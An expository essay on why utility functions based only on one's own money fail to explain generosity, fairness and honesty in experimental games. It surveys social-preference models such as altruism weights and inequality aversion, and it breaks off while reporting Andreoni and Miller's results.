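# Moral considerations in formal models of choice: why utility functions over money fall short and what can replace them

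## What a utility function is, and how money became its input

A formal model of choice describes mathematically how someone decides between options. Most such models in economics contain a utility function, which gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. If a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe her ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0. In practice, economists often base the numbers on money alone, so options that bring the chooser more dollars get higher numbers. Such models don't easily explain why people give to strangers, keep costly promises or decline to lie for profit. Since the 1970s, researchers have proposed several ways to include these considerations in the mathematics. Understanding what they changed requires the general theory of utility, in which money has no special role.

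### From preferences to numbers

The theory starts from preferences, which are one person's comparisons between options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a function u represents a person's preferences if u(A) is no greater than u(B) exactly when the person finds B at least as good as A. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options, even if only to judge them equally good. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

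The usual defence of transitivity is the money-pump argument. Someone who will swap A for B and B for C, yet strictly prefers A to C, will pay a little to get A back once she holds C. She then has A again, but less money. Completeness is easier to doubt, because a person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many economists avoid this problem by identifying preference with choice, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice, which allows for people who have formed no judgement.

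Numbers that record only the order of someone's preferences are of little use when choices involve risk. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Her ranking does not show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. One can find out by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjusting the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the lottery gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Giving Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5 would work just as well, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. For the same reason, the numbers cannot be used to compare people. Another traveller might give identical answers but dislike all three cities.

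This way of measuring assumes that the traveller values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The average is the lottery's expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of option L, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit the formula. The preferences must be complete and transitive over lotteries as well as sure things, and they must satisfy two further axioms.

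Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. This means no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing a tiny chance of it. People accept a tiny chance of death for as little as $10, for example, when they cross the road to pick up a $10 bill. Some moral rules still seem to violate the axiom. Independence requires that an outcome shared by two lotteries, with the same probability in each, make no difference to how they rank. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields A with the same probability and C otherwise.

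Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some function u, and anyone who maximises such an expected value satisfies the axioms. The theorem does not require that people calculate anything, or that a quantity of satisfaction exists in their heads.

### What counts as an outcome

The axioms constrain how preferences relate to one another, but not what an outcome can contain. *Decision Theory* (Eggleston, 2017), a chapter on the subject's place in moral philosophy, gives the example of a doctor facing an outbreak of disease. A conventional antibiotic is certain to achieve partial eradication. An experimental one has a 30% chance of complete eradication and a 70% chance of changing nothing. If complete eradication, partial eradication and no change have utilities of 5, 2 and 1, the conventional drug has an expected utility of 2 and the experimental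 drug has 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, so the doctor should use the experimental drug. The calculation doesn't involve money. An outcome could also be "I won the contract by lying", and a person can rank it below "I told the truth and lost the contract" without breaking any axiom.

"People maximise utility" and "people maximise money" are therefore different claims. A miser and a saint can both maximise utility if each chooses consistently. The claim about money adds an assumption about what people want, and an anonymous gift to a stranger is evidence against it.

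Whether a person's choices break the axioms can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the other 66 pay $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch and take the chance of $2,500. The switch violates the independence axiom, because in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. Yet winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may feel worse than winning nothing otherwise. If the two count as different outcomes, the inconsistency disappears. The same freedom in describing outcomes allows a utility function to include moral considerations, and it has led to the complaint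 that utility can fit any behaviour.

### How money got in

Before the idea of utility was introduced, early writers on probability valued a gamble at its average winnings. A coin game known as the St Petersburg lottery showed the problem with this rule. The game pays $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third and so on. The average winnings are infinite, but nobody would pay a fortune to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the money instead, so that each further dollar counts for less. For a player with no other wealth, the game is then worth the same as a sure $4. Value was no longer proportional to money in Bernoulli's account, but it still depended only on money.

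Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept money for convenience. They were interested in strategy, where each person's result depends on what others do, and wanted everything else to be as simple as possible. So they assumed that everyone in the economy aims at money, and that money is perfectly divisible, freely transferable and identical to whatever satisfaction people seek. Money is convenient because dollars, unlike utilities, stay the same when they pass from one person to another.

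Researchers can also induce preferences by paying people. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, started from the premise that studying "suitably motivated" people in laboratories can help develop and verify theories of the whole economy. In what Smith called induced value theory, the experimenter pays participants according to what they do, which gives them known reasons to prefer one result to another. This works to the extent that participants want more money and care little about anything else in the task. That may be a fair assumption when they are buying and selling imaginary goods, but it is a much stronger one when they are dividing $10 with a stranger.

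Eggleston observes that decision theory more broadly usually starts from the pursuit of self-interest or well-being, and that fairness, justice and the golden rule are largely absent from it. Together, these habits led modelers to default to own-money utility, a utility function whose only input is the chooser's own monetary payoff.

### The material game and the players' motives

Experimenters who pay participants control the payments but not how the participants value them. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, criticized much experimental work on these grounds. A material game, which Weibull calls a "game protocol", describes who can do what and how much money each combination of acts pays. It is not yet a game in the mathematical sense, because a game also includes each player's preferences over everything that might happen. Experimenters set the rules, instructions and payments,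 but they have to infer the participants' preferences from their choices.

Weibull's example is a small bargaining task. A proposer offers a responder either half of a sum of money or a tenth of it. The half goes through automatically, but the responder may refuse the tenth, and then both get nothing. Early experimenters predicted that the proposer would offer a tenth and the responder would take it. That prediction rests on five assumptions at once:

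- the responder prefers a tenth to nothing;
- the responder acts on that preference;
- the proposer knows both of these facts, or thinks them likely enough;
- the proposer prefers nine tenths to half;
- the proposer acts on that preference and that knowledge.

When responders refuse, as many do, at least one assumption has failed. Researchers at first blamed game theory's method of reasoning backwards from the last move. Weibull replied that they had never established which game the participants were playing. The task has three possible endings, which each player can strictly rank in six ways, so the same material game is compatible with 36 different games. Suppose a responder likes the equal split best and would rather both players get nothing than accept a tenth. A purely selfish proposer who knows this will offer half, as backward reasoning predicts.

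Mathematically, a utility function can assign different values to two endings with the same payments. A person may gladly take $50 from a friend but decline it on learning that the friend stole it. Weibull uses stolen money as an example of how the way a payment came about can matter to a player. Formal game theory allows for this, and it was experimenters who added the restriction to money.

### The standard tasks

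Most of the evidence comes from a few games with material payoffs. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) brings together their rules and focuses on games that strangers play anonymously and only once, so that no player can build a reputation or expect a favour in return. The dollar amounts below are illustrative.

In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, receives $10 and chooses how much, if any, to give to a recipient who starts with nothing and cannot respond. A dictator who gives x dollars keeps 10 − x dollars. If the dictator's utility increases with their own money and depends on nothing else, the predicted gift is zero.

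In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder rejects, neither gets anything. In a simultaneous version, the responder names the smallest acceptable offer without seeing the actual one. A responder whose utility depends only on their own money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. A generous offer is hard to interpret because it may come from kindness or from fear of rejection. The dictator game removes the second explanation because the recipient cannot reject the offer.

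In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the row player's payoff in dollars first, then the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays a player $5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if the other defects. If both players care only about their own money, mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Each player then gets $1, though both would have gotten $3 by cooperating.

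The public-goods game extends the conflict to a group of n people. Each starts with an endowment e and puts some part of it, c, into a common pool. Player i ends up with

e − cᵢ + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where α, the share of the pool that goes to every player, lies between 1/n and 1. Let four people have $10 each, and let α be 0.5. If all of them contribute everything, each receives $20; if nobody contributes, each keeps $10. But every dollar that a player puts in brings that player back only 50 cents, so own-money utility predicts contributions of zero. A lone contributor who puts in the full $10 finishes with $5, while the other three finish with $15.

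Two further tasks measure honesty. In the sender-receiver game, only the sender knows what two options pay. For example, Option A might give the sender $5 and the receiver $6, while Option B gives the sender $6 and the receiver $5. The sender tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver then picks one. A sender with own-money utility who expects the receiver to follow the advice will lie and recommend B to gain an extra dollar. One who expects the receiver to disbelieve the advice will truthfully recommend A, but only so that the receiver picks B.

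In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die under a cup, where nobody else can see it, and reports the number. Payment depends only on the report. If each point pays a dollar, a participant whose utility depends only on their own money would report a six every time. The experimenter can't catch any individual lying, but if everyone in a large group reports honestly, each number should appear about one sixth of the time. An excess of high numbers therefore shows roughly how many people lied.

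### What else could go into the function

The dictator with $10 might give $5 away because she thinks it wrong to keep all the money she got by luck. Her own-money utility from giving x is 10 − x, which is highest when x is zero. Any other function that rises with her own money, including Bernoulli's logarithm, is also highest there. It is implausible that she miscalculated because, as Capraro and colleagues point out, anyone can see which choice pays most in a dictator game. Other decision rules, such as minimising regret or picking the option with the best worst case, also lead to keeping all $10 if only her own money counts.

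Her thought that keeping everything would be wrong is a moral intangible, a consideration of right and wrong that affects choice but is not an amount of money. Other examples are honesty, duty and promises. But the gift alone does not show that a moral intangible affected her choice, because several different additions to her utility function would produce the same gift.

The smallest addition to her utility function is other people's money. She may put some value on the recipient's having $5, or dislike having more than the recipient. Her utility function then takes in two payments instead of one, but it is still payoff-based, meaning that its only inputs are the monetary payoffs of the people involved. Economists use the term "social preferences" for preferences of this kind that depend on other people's money as well as one's own. Much of the literature calls payoff-based utility "outcome-based",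 which can mislead, because for von Neumann and Morgenstern an outcome could be anything, whereas in "outcome-based" it means only who gets how much money.

Other additions go beyond payments. The act itself may matter to her if she thinks that one ought to share, just as a person in the die-roll task may report a two because the roll was a two. She may be following an injunctive norm, which is what she believes others approve or disapprove of, or a personal norm, which is what she thinks is right regardless of what others approve of. Capraro and colleagues call a preference for doing what one views as right a moral preference when monetary payoffs alone cannot express it.

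Beliefs may also matter. The dictator may give because she thinks the recipient expects something and would be disappointed, and a responder may refuse a small offer because of what she infers about the proposer's intentions. The wording of the task may matter too. An experimenter can hand the $10 to the dictator and invite her to give, or hand it to the recipient and invite the dictator to take. Both versions allow the same final divisions of the money, but ending up with all $10 means giving nothing in the first version and taking everything the recipient has in the second.

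## Where own-money utility fails

In the games just described, own-money utility predicts that players will never give money away, reject a positive offer or cooperate. Economists have tested these predictions in hundreds of experiments, and many participants violate each one, though some behave as predicted.

### What people do in the games

In *Dictator games* (2011), Christoph Engel pooled the results of 616 experiments. Dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average, and 36% of them gave nothing. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked the data in 2014. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, they found the results robust except for versions in which dictators can also take money. For *Are women more generous than men?* (2021), Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson collected raw data from other researchers and found that the 11,829 dictators in standard games gave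 an average of 28.2%.

Dictators' choices cluster at giving nothing and giving half, so few give close to the average. Own-money utility exactly predicts the choices of the roughly one third who give nothing, but it fails to predict that others give half.

In the ultimatum game, proposers in industrialised societies offer 40% to 50% on average (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019, *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*). Responders tend to see offers below 20% or 30% as unfair, and often reject them. Capraro and colleagues report that proposers typically offer more than they themselves think necessary to avoid rejection, so fear of rejection does not seem to fully explain their offers.

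Rejections are harder to reconcile with own-money utility. The responder moves last, so turning down $2 means leaving with $0, and no belief about the proposer can make that profitable. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%.

In a 1995 survey of 130 versions of the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, David Sally found an average cooperation rate of just under half, although some versions let players talk or play each other repeatedly. John Ledyard reported in a survey from the same year that people who play a public-goods game once, or for the first time, usually contribute 40% to 60% of their money. In the four-person game described earlier, someone who contributes half of their $10 loses $2.50 by doing so, whatever the others do.

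### Confusion

Participants who misread the instructions might give money away by accident. *Gender differences in altruism on Mechanical Turk* (Brañas-Garza, Capraro and Rascón-Ramírez, 2018) pooled online experiments that screened for this. Each dictator had to identify the choice that would earn them the most money and the choice that would earn the recipient the most. The 3,583 dictators who got both right still gave 30.8% of their endowment on average.

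The dictators were dividing only 10 or 20 cents, so each gave up very little. But in one of the experiments, 43.5% of dictators gave nothing and 43.1% gave exactly half. These two peaks are hard to attribute to error, because random mistakes would have scattered gifts across the whole range.

Confusion is a bigger problem for the evidence on public goods, where finding the selfish choice takes arithmetic. In *Cooperation in public-goods experiments* (1995), James Andreoni estimated that about three quarters of participants were cooperative. About half of these misunderstood the incentives, while the other half contributed even though they knew they would earn the most by contributing nothing. Raw contribution rates therefore overstate how many people knowingly give up money, but many still do.

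### Hidden self-interest

A selfish person can have good reasons to be generous to someone they will meet again. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and after each round there is a probability δ that they play another. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates earns $3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns $5 once and $1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well whenever δ is 1/2 or more. Own-money utility can therefore explain a good deal of cooperation between neighbours or trading partners.

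When the players meet only once, δ is zero and defecting always pays a dollar or two more than cooperating. If they are also anonymous, they can't earn returned favours or a good reputation by cooperating.

Most dictator game experiments hide the dictator's identity from the recipient but not from the experimenter. In a double-blind experiment, the experimenter cannot link choices to people either. In studies that Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran in the 1990s, double-blinding cut giving by about half. Some, but not all, of the generosity in ordinary dictator games therefore seems to depend on being observed.

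Participants may also bring habits from daily life, where most encounters can be repeated or noticed, and they may well have learned to be generous there. But a person who gives out of habit when giving cannot earn them anything is still not maximising their own money, so own-money utility mispredicts the choice however the habit began.

### Larger sums of money

People may act less selfishly in experiments because only a few dollars are at stake. To test this cheaply, researchers have run ultimatum games in places where local incomes were low relative to their budgets. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, recruited students at an Indonesian university. They all played first for 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50 at the time, and then with a different partner for the same amount, 8 times as much or 40 times as much. The largest sum was about three times a participant's monthly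 spending.

| Amount to divide | Average offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rupiah | 39.9% | 69.2% |
| 40,000 rupiah | 44.8% | 91.2% |
| 200,000 rupiah | 41.9% | 89.7% |

Proposers did not become stingier when more was at stake. A selfish proposer might do the same, since a rejection loses more money when the sum is large. Responders accepted more often at higher stakes, but about one in ten still refused their share of the largest sum. Each row covers only around 30 pairs, so the percentages are rough.

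Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, raised the stakes much further. They ran the game in villages in northeast India for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest being roughly a year's income. Low offers are normally too rare at high stakes to show how responders treat them, so the researchers nudged proposers towards making them. Rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose. According to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected one offer out of 24 at about a year's income, but still rejected more than a quarter at about a month's income.

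Responders thus seem willing to give up money to reject an offer, up to a point. Own-money utility approximates their behavior well when the sums are very large, but it cannot explain why they would give up any money at all.

Stakes have less effect on what people offer. Across 31 studies, Larney and colleagues found that higher stakes reduced ultimatum offers by only 0.02 standard deviations and dictators' gifts by 0.14. The drop in gifts is equivalent to about 3.5 percentage points, based on the spread of gifts in the data that Bilén and colleagues collected. Gifts fell more in studies that raised the stakes more. In a public-goods experiment, Kocher, Martinsson and Visser found that larger sums made no difference to cooperation.

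### Other decision rules

People might care only about their own money but choose by some rule other than maximising expected utility. Maximin selects the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what an option pays and what the best option would have paid in the same circumstances.

A dictator with $10 faces no uncertainty. Giving x dollars leaves exactly 10 − x, so the worst-case payoff is highest when x is zero. The regret is 10 − (10 − x) = x, which is also lowest when x is zero. Maximin and minimax regret therefore both recommend giving nothing.

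Both also recommend defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating can leave a player with $0, while defecting guarantees at least $1. Cooperating brings a regret of $2 if the other player cooperates and $1 if the other defects, while defecting brings none. The same reasoning applies whenever one option pays more than the alternatives no matter what anyone else does, as when deciding whether to contribute to a public good or accept an offer.

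Minimax regret does better with ultimatum offers. Suppose a proposer dividing 10 dollars has no idea how little the responder will accept. If the responder accepts an offer of x dollars, the proposer's regret could be as large as x, because the responder might have taken almost nothing. If the responder rejects it, the regret could be almost 10 − x, because a slightly higher offer might have succeeded. The larger of these two numbers is smallest when x is 5, so a selfish proposer could offer half to limit regret. But this does not explain why responders reject low offers, or why dictators give half to people who cannot reject anything.

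### Is generosity a product of the laboratory?

Steven Levitt and John List raised a broader objection in *What do laboratory experiments measuring social preferences reveal about the real world?* (2007). Participants know that researchers are studying them. In the dictator game, the experimenter gives them money they did nothing to earn and asks how much of it they would like to give away. In this odd situation, they may behave better than they would elsewhere.

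Capraro and colleagues cite several studies in which people were less generous when nobody could monitor them. In a dictator game run by Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002), the dictators earned their money by answering test questions, and nobody could trace their decisions. More than nine in ten kept everything.

These results are a strong reason not to treat 28% as a measure of how generous people are in general. They are a weaker defense of own-money utility, because the experimenter doesn't pay participants for looking generous, so people who give to avoid disapproval are still giving up money for something else. Levitt and List accept this, and in their own model people weigh money against a moral cost that rises when others are watching.

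People also pass up money when they don't know they are in an experiment. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and similar places in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case containing business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held about $13 in local currency.

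Employees who cared only about their own money would be more tempted to keep a lost wallet if it had cash in it. Yet the employees in the study contacted the owner about 51% of the time when the wallet contained money and 40% of the time when it did not. In three countries, some wallets held about $94, and the rate rose to 72%. Some employees may have feared getting caught, but fear could explain the pattern only if it grew faster with the amount of money than the temptation did. Concern for the owner, or reluctance to feel like a thief, fits the pattern more easily.

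Generosity in experimental games may not predict generosity outside them. In *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez compared participants' choices in several games with their responses to requests for help and donations outside the games, and with their reports of past behaviour. The games predicted both poorly. In 2023 Xinghua Wang and Navarro-Martinez attributed part of the problem to measurement error, because a single choice is a noisy measure of someone's social preferences. Averaging several choices improved the predictions.

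Researchers should therefore be wary of judging a person's character by one gift in a dictator game. But this caution does not support own-money utility, which does not predict donations and unpaid help outside the laboratory either.

### Where own-money utility works

Own-money utility predicts behavior much better in competitive markets. In a common experiment called a double auction, buyers announce what they will pay and sellers announce what they will accept. The experimenter tells each buyer privately what one unit is worth to them, tells each seller what it costs to supply one, and pays each trader whatever they gain by trading.

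Suppose four buyers have values of $10, $8, $6 and $4, and four sellers have costs of $3, $5, $7 and $9. Theory predicts two trades at a price between $6 and $7, because exactly two buyers and two sellers can gain from trading at such a price. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examined data from 2,000 classroom experiments and found that prices and quantities in double auctions came close to the theoretical predictions.

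One-sided market outcomes don't show that traders are selfish. In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues ran an ultimatum game and a market experiment in four countries. In the market, nine buyers competed for one seller's object and bid the price up until the seller received nearly all the gains. Cameron notes that bargaining differed somewhat between countries, but market behavior did not.

A buyer who preferred an even split could not have brought one about, because if that buyer had bid only half, another would have bid more and the seller would have accepted the higher bid. The first buyer would have given up any chance of a profit without making the division more equal. An ultimatum responder who rejects a low offer also loses money, but no rival can accept the offer instead, so the proposer loses too.

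## Adding other people's money: altruism, inequality aversion and total welfare

Including other people's money in the utility function is the smallest change that might account for generous dictators and for responders who turn down $2. In *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, Capraro and Perc (2021) trace formal models of this kind back to 1994. Economists have since proposed several more, usually to correct a wrong prediction of an earlier model.

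### A fixed weight on other people's money

John Ledyard, who surveyed the public-goods experiments, proposed the simplest version. Person i adds a fraction of everyone else's money to their own:

uᵢ = xᵢ + aᵢ × (total money of everyone else)

Here xᵢ is i's own money, and aᵢ is the value i puts on a dollar going to somebody else. This value is zero for a selfish person, positive for an altruist and negative for someone spiteful.

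A modest weight on other people's money is enough to explain contributions to a public good. In the four-person game described earlier, each dollar contributed costs the giver 50 cents and brings the other three players $1.50 between them, so anyone with a weight above 1/3 contributes everything. Spite, which is a negative weight, can explain rejections. A responder offered $2 out of $10 gets utility 2 + 8a from accepting and zero from rejecting, and so rejects if the weight a is below −1/4.

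The function is worse at predicting what dictators give. Giving x dollars yields a utility of 10 − x + ax, which rises with x only if the weight a is greater than 1. A dictator therefore gives away all $10 if a is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. No weight makes a dictator strictly prefer to give half, though half is one of the two most common choices.

Adding the other player's money with a weight a also has an odd result in the prisoner's dilemma, where someone with a weight of 1/2 would cooperate only with people who defect. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3a and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation requires a weight above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5a and defecting is worth 1 + a, so cooperation requires only a weight above 1/4.

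Since some people reject offers and others give money away, the weight must at least vary from person to person. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) examined whether a mixture of altruistic and spiteful people could explain ultimatum bargaining. Rejection rates indicate how many responders are spiteful, and how strongly. Proposers come from the same population, so the same mixture should also explain their offers. Given the mixture inferred from rejections, however, proposers should have demanded much more than they did.

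### A weight that depends on the other person

Levine's solution was to let people care more about those who are themselves altruistic. With two players, the function becomes

uᵢ = xᵢ + [(aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ)] × xⱼ

where aⱼ is the other player's altruism and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much it matters to i. If λ is 0, this is Ledyard's function. If λ is 1, the weight is the average of the two players' altruism.

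Suppose λ is 1 and a mildly altruistic responder, with a = 0.1, believes that the proposer has a weight of −0.8. The average of the two weights is −0.35, so accepting $2 is worth 2 − 0.35 × 8 = −0.80, and the responder rejects the offer. With a fixed weight of 0.1, the same person would have accepted. Players cannot see each other's altruism, but a greedy demand is evidence of spite, which gives proposers another reason to be moderate. Strictly, utility now depends on a belief about what the other person is like as well as on money.

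Levine fitted this function to ultimatum games from four countries and then tested it on other games. In one, two players take turns choosing whether to grab 80% of a pot or pass, which doubles the pot. Selfish players should grab at once, but only 8% of participants did. Levine used choices in the last round to estimate how altruistic the altruists were. With every parameter fixed, the function was broadly consistent with play in the earlier rounds. It also matched contributions to public goods reasonably well.

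Levine's model still cannot explain why people give money away in ordinary dictator games. Levine assumed that everyone values another person's dollar less than their own (a weight below 1), so the model predicts that every dictator keeps all $10.

### Inequality aversion

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt started from a different idea in 1999. In their model, some people dislike having less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike having more. For two players, the function that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed is

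uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Each "max" term is the size of the gap in one direction, or zero if there is none. α (unrelated to the α in the public-goods formula) is the utility i loses for each dollar behind, and β is the utility i loses for each dollar ahead. In larger groups, i averages these losses over all the other players and ignores inequality among them.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1, because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to be less far ahead. They also assumed that β is no greater than α. In a 1989 study by George Loewenstein and colleagues, participants ranked divisions of money between themselves and another person, and falling behind bothered them more than getting ahead. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 would be willing to give up a dollar to make someone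 who has more lose $1.25.

#### Rejecting offers

Let s be the share offered to an ultimatum responder. If s is below one half, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), because the proposer keeps 1 − s and the gap is 1 − 2s. Rejecting is worth zero, since both players get nothing. The responder therefore rejects any share below

α / (1 + 2α)

With an α of 1, the threshold is one third. An offer of $3 out of $10 is worth 3 − (7 − 3) = −1, so the responder rejects it, while an offer of $4 is worth 4 − (6 − 4) = 2. The threshold approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so everyone accepts an equal split.

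Fehr and Schmidt chose a rough distribution of α to match the ultimatum evidence.

| α | Share of people | Smallest acceptable offer out of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | any |
| 0.5 | 30% | $2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | $3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | $4.44 |

A selfish proposer who faces these responders should offer about a third. An offer of $3.33 leaves the proposer $6.67, and 90% of responders accept that offer, so the proposer's expected earnings are $6.00. Offering $2.50 yields an expected $4.50, and offering $4.44 yields $5.56. Some apparently generous proposers may therefore be selfish people who expect others to dislike inequality.

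The threshold is the same share of the money whatever the total, so the linear function predicts the same rejection rate for $10 as for a year's income. That is hard to reconcile with Andersen and colleagues' experiment in Indian villages, where rejections almost disappeared at the highest stakes.

#### Giving all or nothing

A dictator who gives x dollars, up to half of the $10, is still ahead by 10 − 2x. Utility is then

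10 − x − β(10 − 2x) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)x

If β is below 1/2, utility falls with every dollar given, so the dictator keeps everything. If β is above 1/2, utility rises until the two players have equal amounts, so the dictator gives half. A gift of 20% is not the best choice in either case. With $10 to divide and a β of 0.6, the dictator's utility is 4 from keeping everything, 4.4 from giving $2 and 5 from giving $5. With a β of 0.25, the same choices give utilities of 7.5, 6.5 and 5.

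The function thus predicts the two peaks in the dictator data but no gifts between them. In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% of dictators gave an amount between zero and half. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that such results refute the prediction, and suggested letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the gap. For example, if the penalty is the square of the gap divided by 24, keeping everything is worth 5.83, giving half is worth 5, and giving $2 is worth 6.5, more than any other gift.

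#### Cooperation and competition

Inequality aversion also removes the oddity in the prisoner's dilemma. For a player with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, cooperating is worth 3 against a cooperator, while defecting is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5 and defecting is worth 1. The player therefore wants to match the other's choice, but dislikes being exploited so much that cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a cooperator is at least 6/7.

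If the other player moves first, there is no such risk. Even a selfish first mover should cooperate with someone who will cooperate in return. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more than players who moved simultaneously. Second movers in these experiments often cooperated with cooperators but almost never with defectors.

Contributions to public goods are harder to sustain. In the four-person game, contributing a dollar costs 50 cents and narrows the contributor's lead over each other player by a dollar. Only people with a β above 1/2 would contribute. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have such a β, so the chance that four random players all have one is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. One player who contributes nothing can make the others unwilling to contribute.

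Their model therefore predicts almost no contributions. In the final rounds of the repeated experiments they reviewed, 73% of participants did contribute nothing. But people who play only once typically contribute about half their money, far more than the model predicts.

The outcome changes if players can pay to reduce one another's earnings. A person with a high α will punish someone who earns more by not contributing, and the threat of punishment can get selfish players to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that about 61% of random groups of four could sustain full cooperation this way. In the experiment they used for comparison, roughly 80% of participants contributed everything.

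The same function fits the one-sided market results described earlier. Fehr and Schmidt proved that when several proposers compete for one responder, the responder gets everything, whatever the values of α and β. Their model's main achievement was to explain such different results with one function. But the test was rough, because they had chosen the parameters after seeing the ultimatum data.

#### Equal to whom, and equal to what?

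In Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's 2000 model, people compare themselves with the group as a whole. A person's utility depends on their own money and their share of the group's total. They prefer more money if their share is fixed, and if their amount of money is fixed, they most prefer an equal share, which is 1/n in a group of n.

In this model, dictators can give 20% but never exactly half. Tiny departures from equality barely reduce their utility, so they always gain by keeping one more cent than half. Fehr and Schmidt also objected that the model does not explain whom people punish. Someone who has contributed to a public good can improve their relative share by punishing anyone, including another contributor, but real contributors want to punish the person who contributed nothing.

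An equal split may also be the wrong benchmark when people have worked for the money. Capraro and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues in which participants produced something before dividing the proceeds. Cappelen's team fitted a utility function that rises with the money a person gets and falls with the square of the gap between that amount and what the person considers a fair share.

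About 40% of participants behaved as if the fair division was always equal. Another 43% held people responsible for their effort but not for their talent, and 17% thought each person should get what they had produced. When nobody has earned the money, as in most dictator games, an equal split is fair under all three ideals. Otherwise, the fair share under the last two ideals depends on who did what, which can't be determined from the final payments.

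### When giving changes the total

In an ordinary dictator game, every dollar that helps the recipient also narrows the gap between the players. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) point out in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that the game therefore cannot distinguish altruism from a dislike of inequality. One way to separate the two motives is to vary how much it costs the giver to give the recipient a dollar.

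Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous partner under eight or eleven sets of terms. A student might have 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept and two points if passed on, with each point worth ten cents. Across the tasks, giving the partner a dollar cost the student between 25 cents and $4.

The title refers to the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which roughly requires that someone who picks division A when B was available does not later pick B when they could have had A with money to spare. Only three students broke the axiom by more than a trivial amount. The test was demanding, because 78% of people choosing at random would have violated the axiom with eight tasks and 95% with eleven. The students' generosity was consistent enough for a utility function to describe it.

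Many students followed a simple rule exactly:

- 22.7% kept everything, so their utility was their own money;
- 14.2% always equalised the two payoffs, as if utility were whichever payoff was smaller;
- 6.2% maximised the total, keeping every token when it was worth more to them and passing on every token when it was worth more to their partner.

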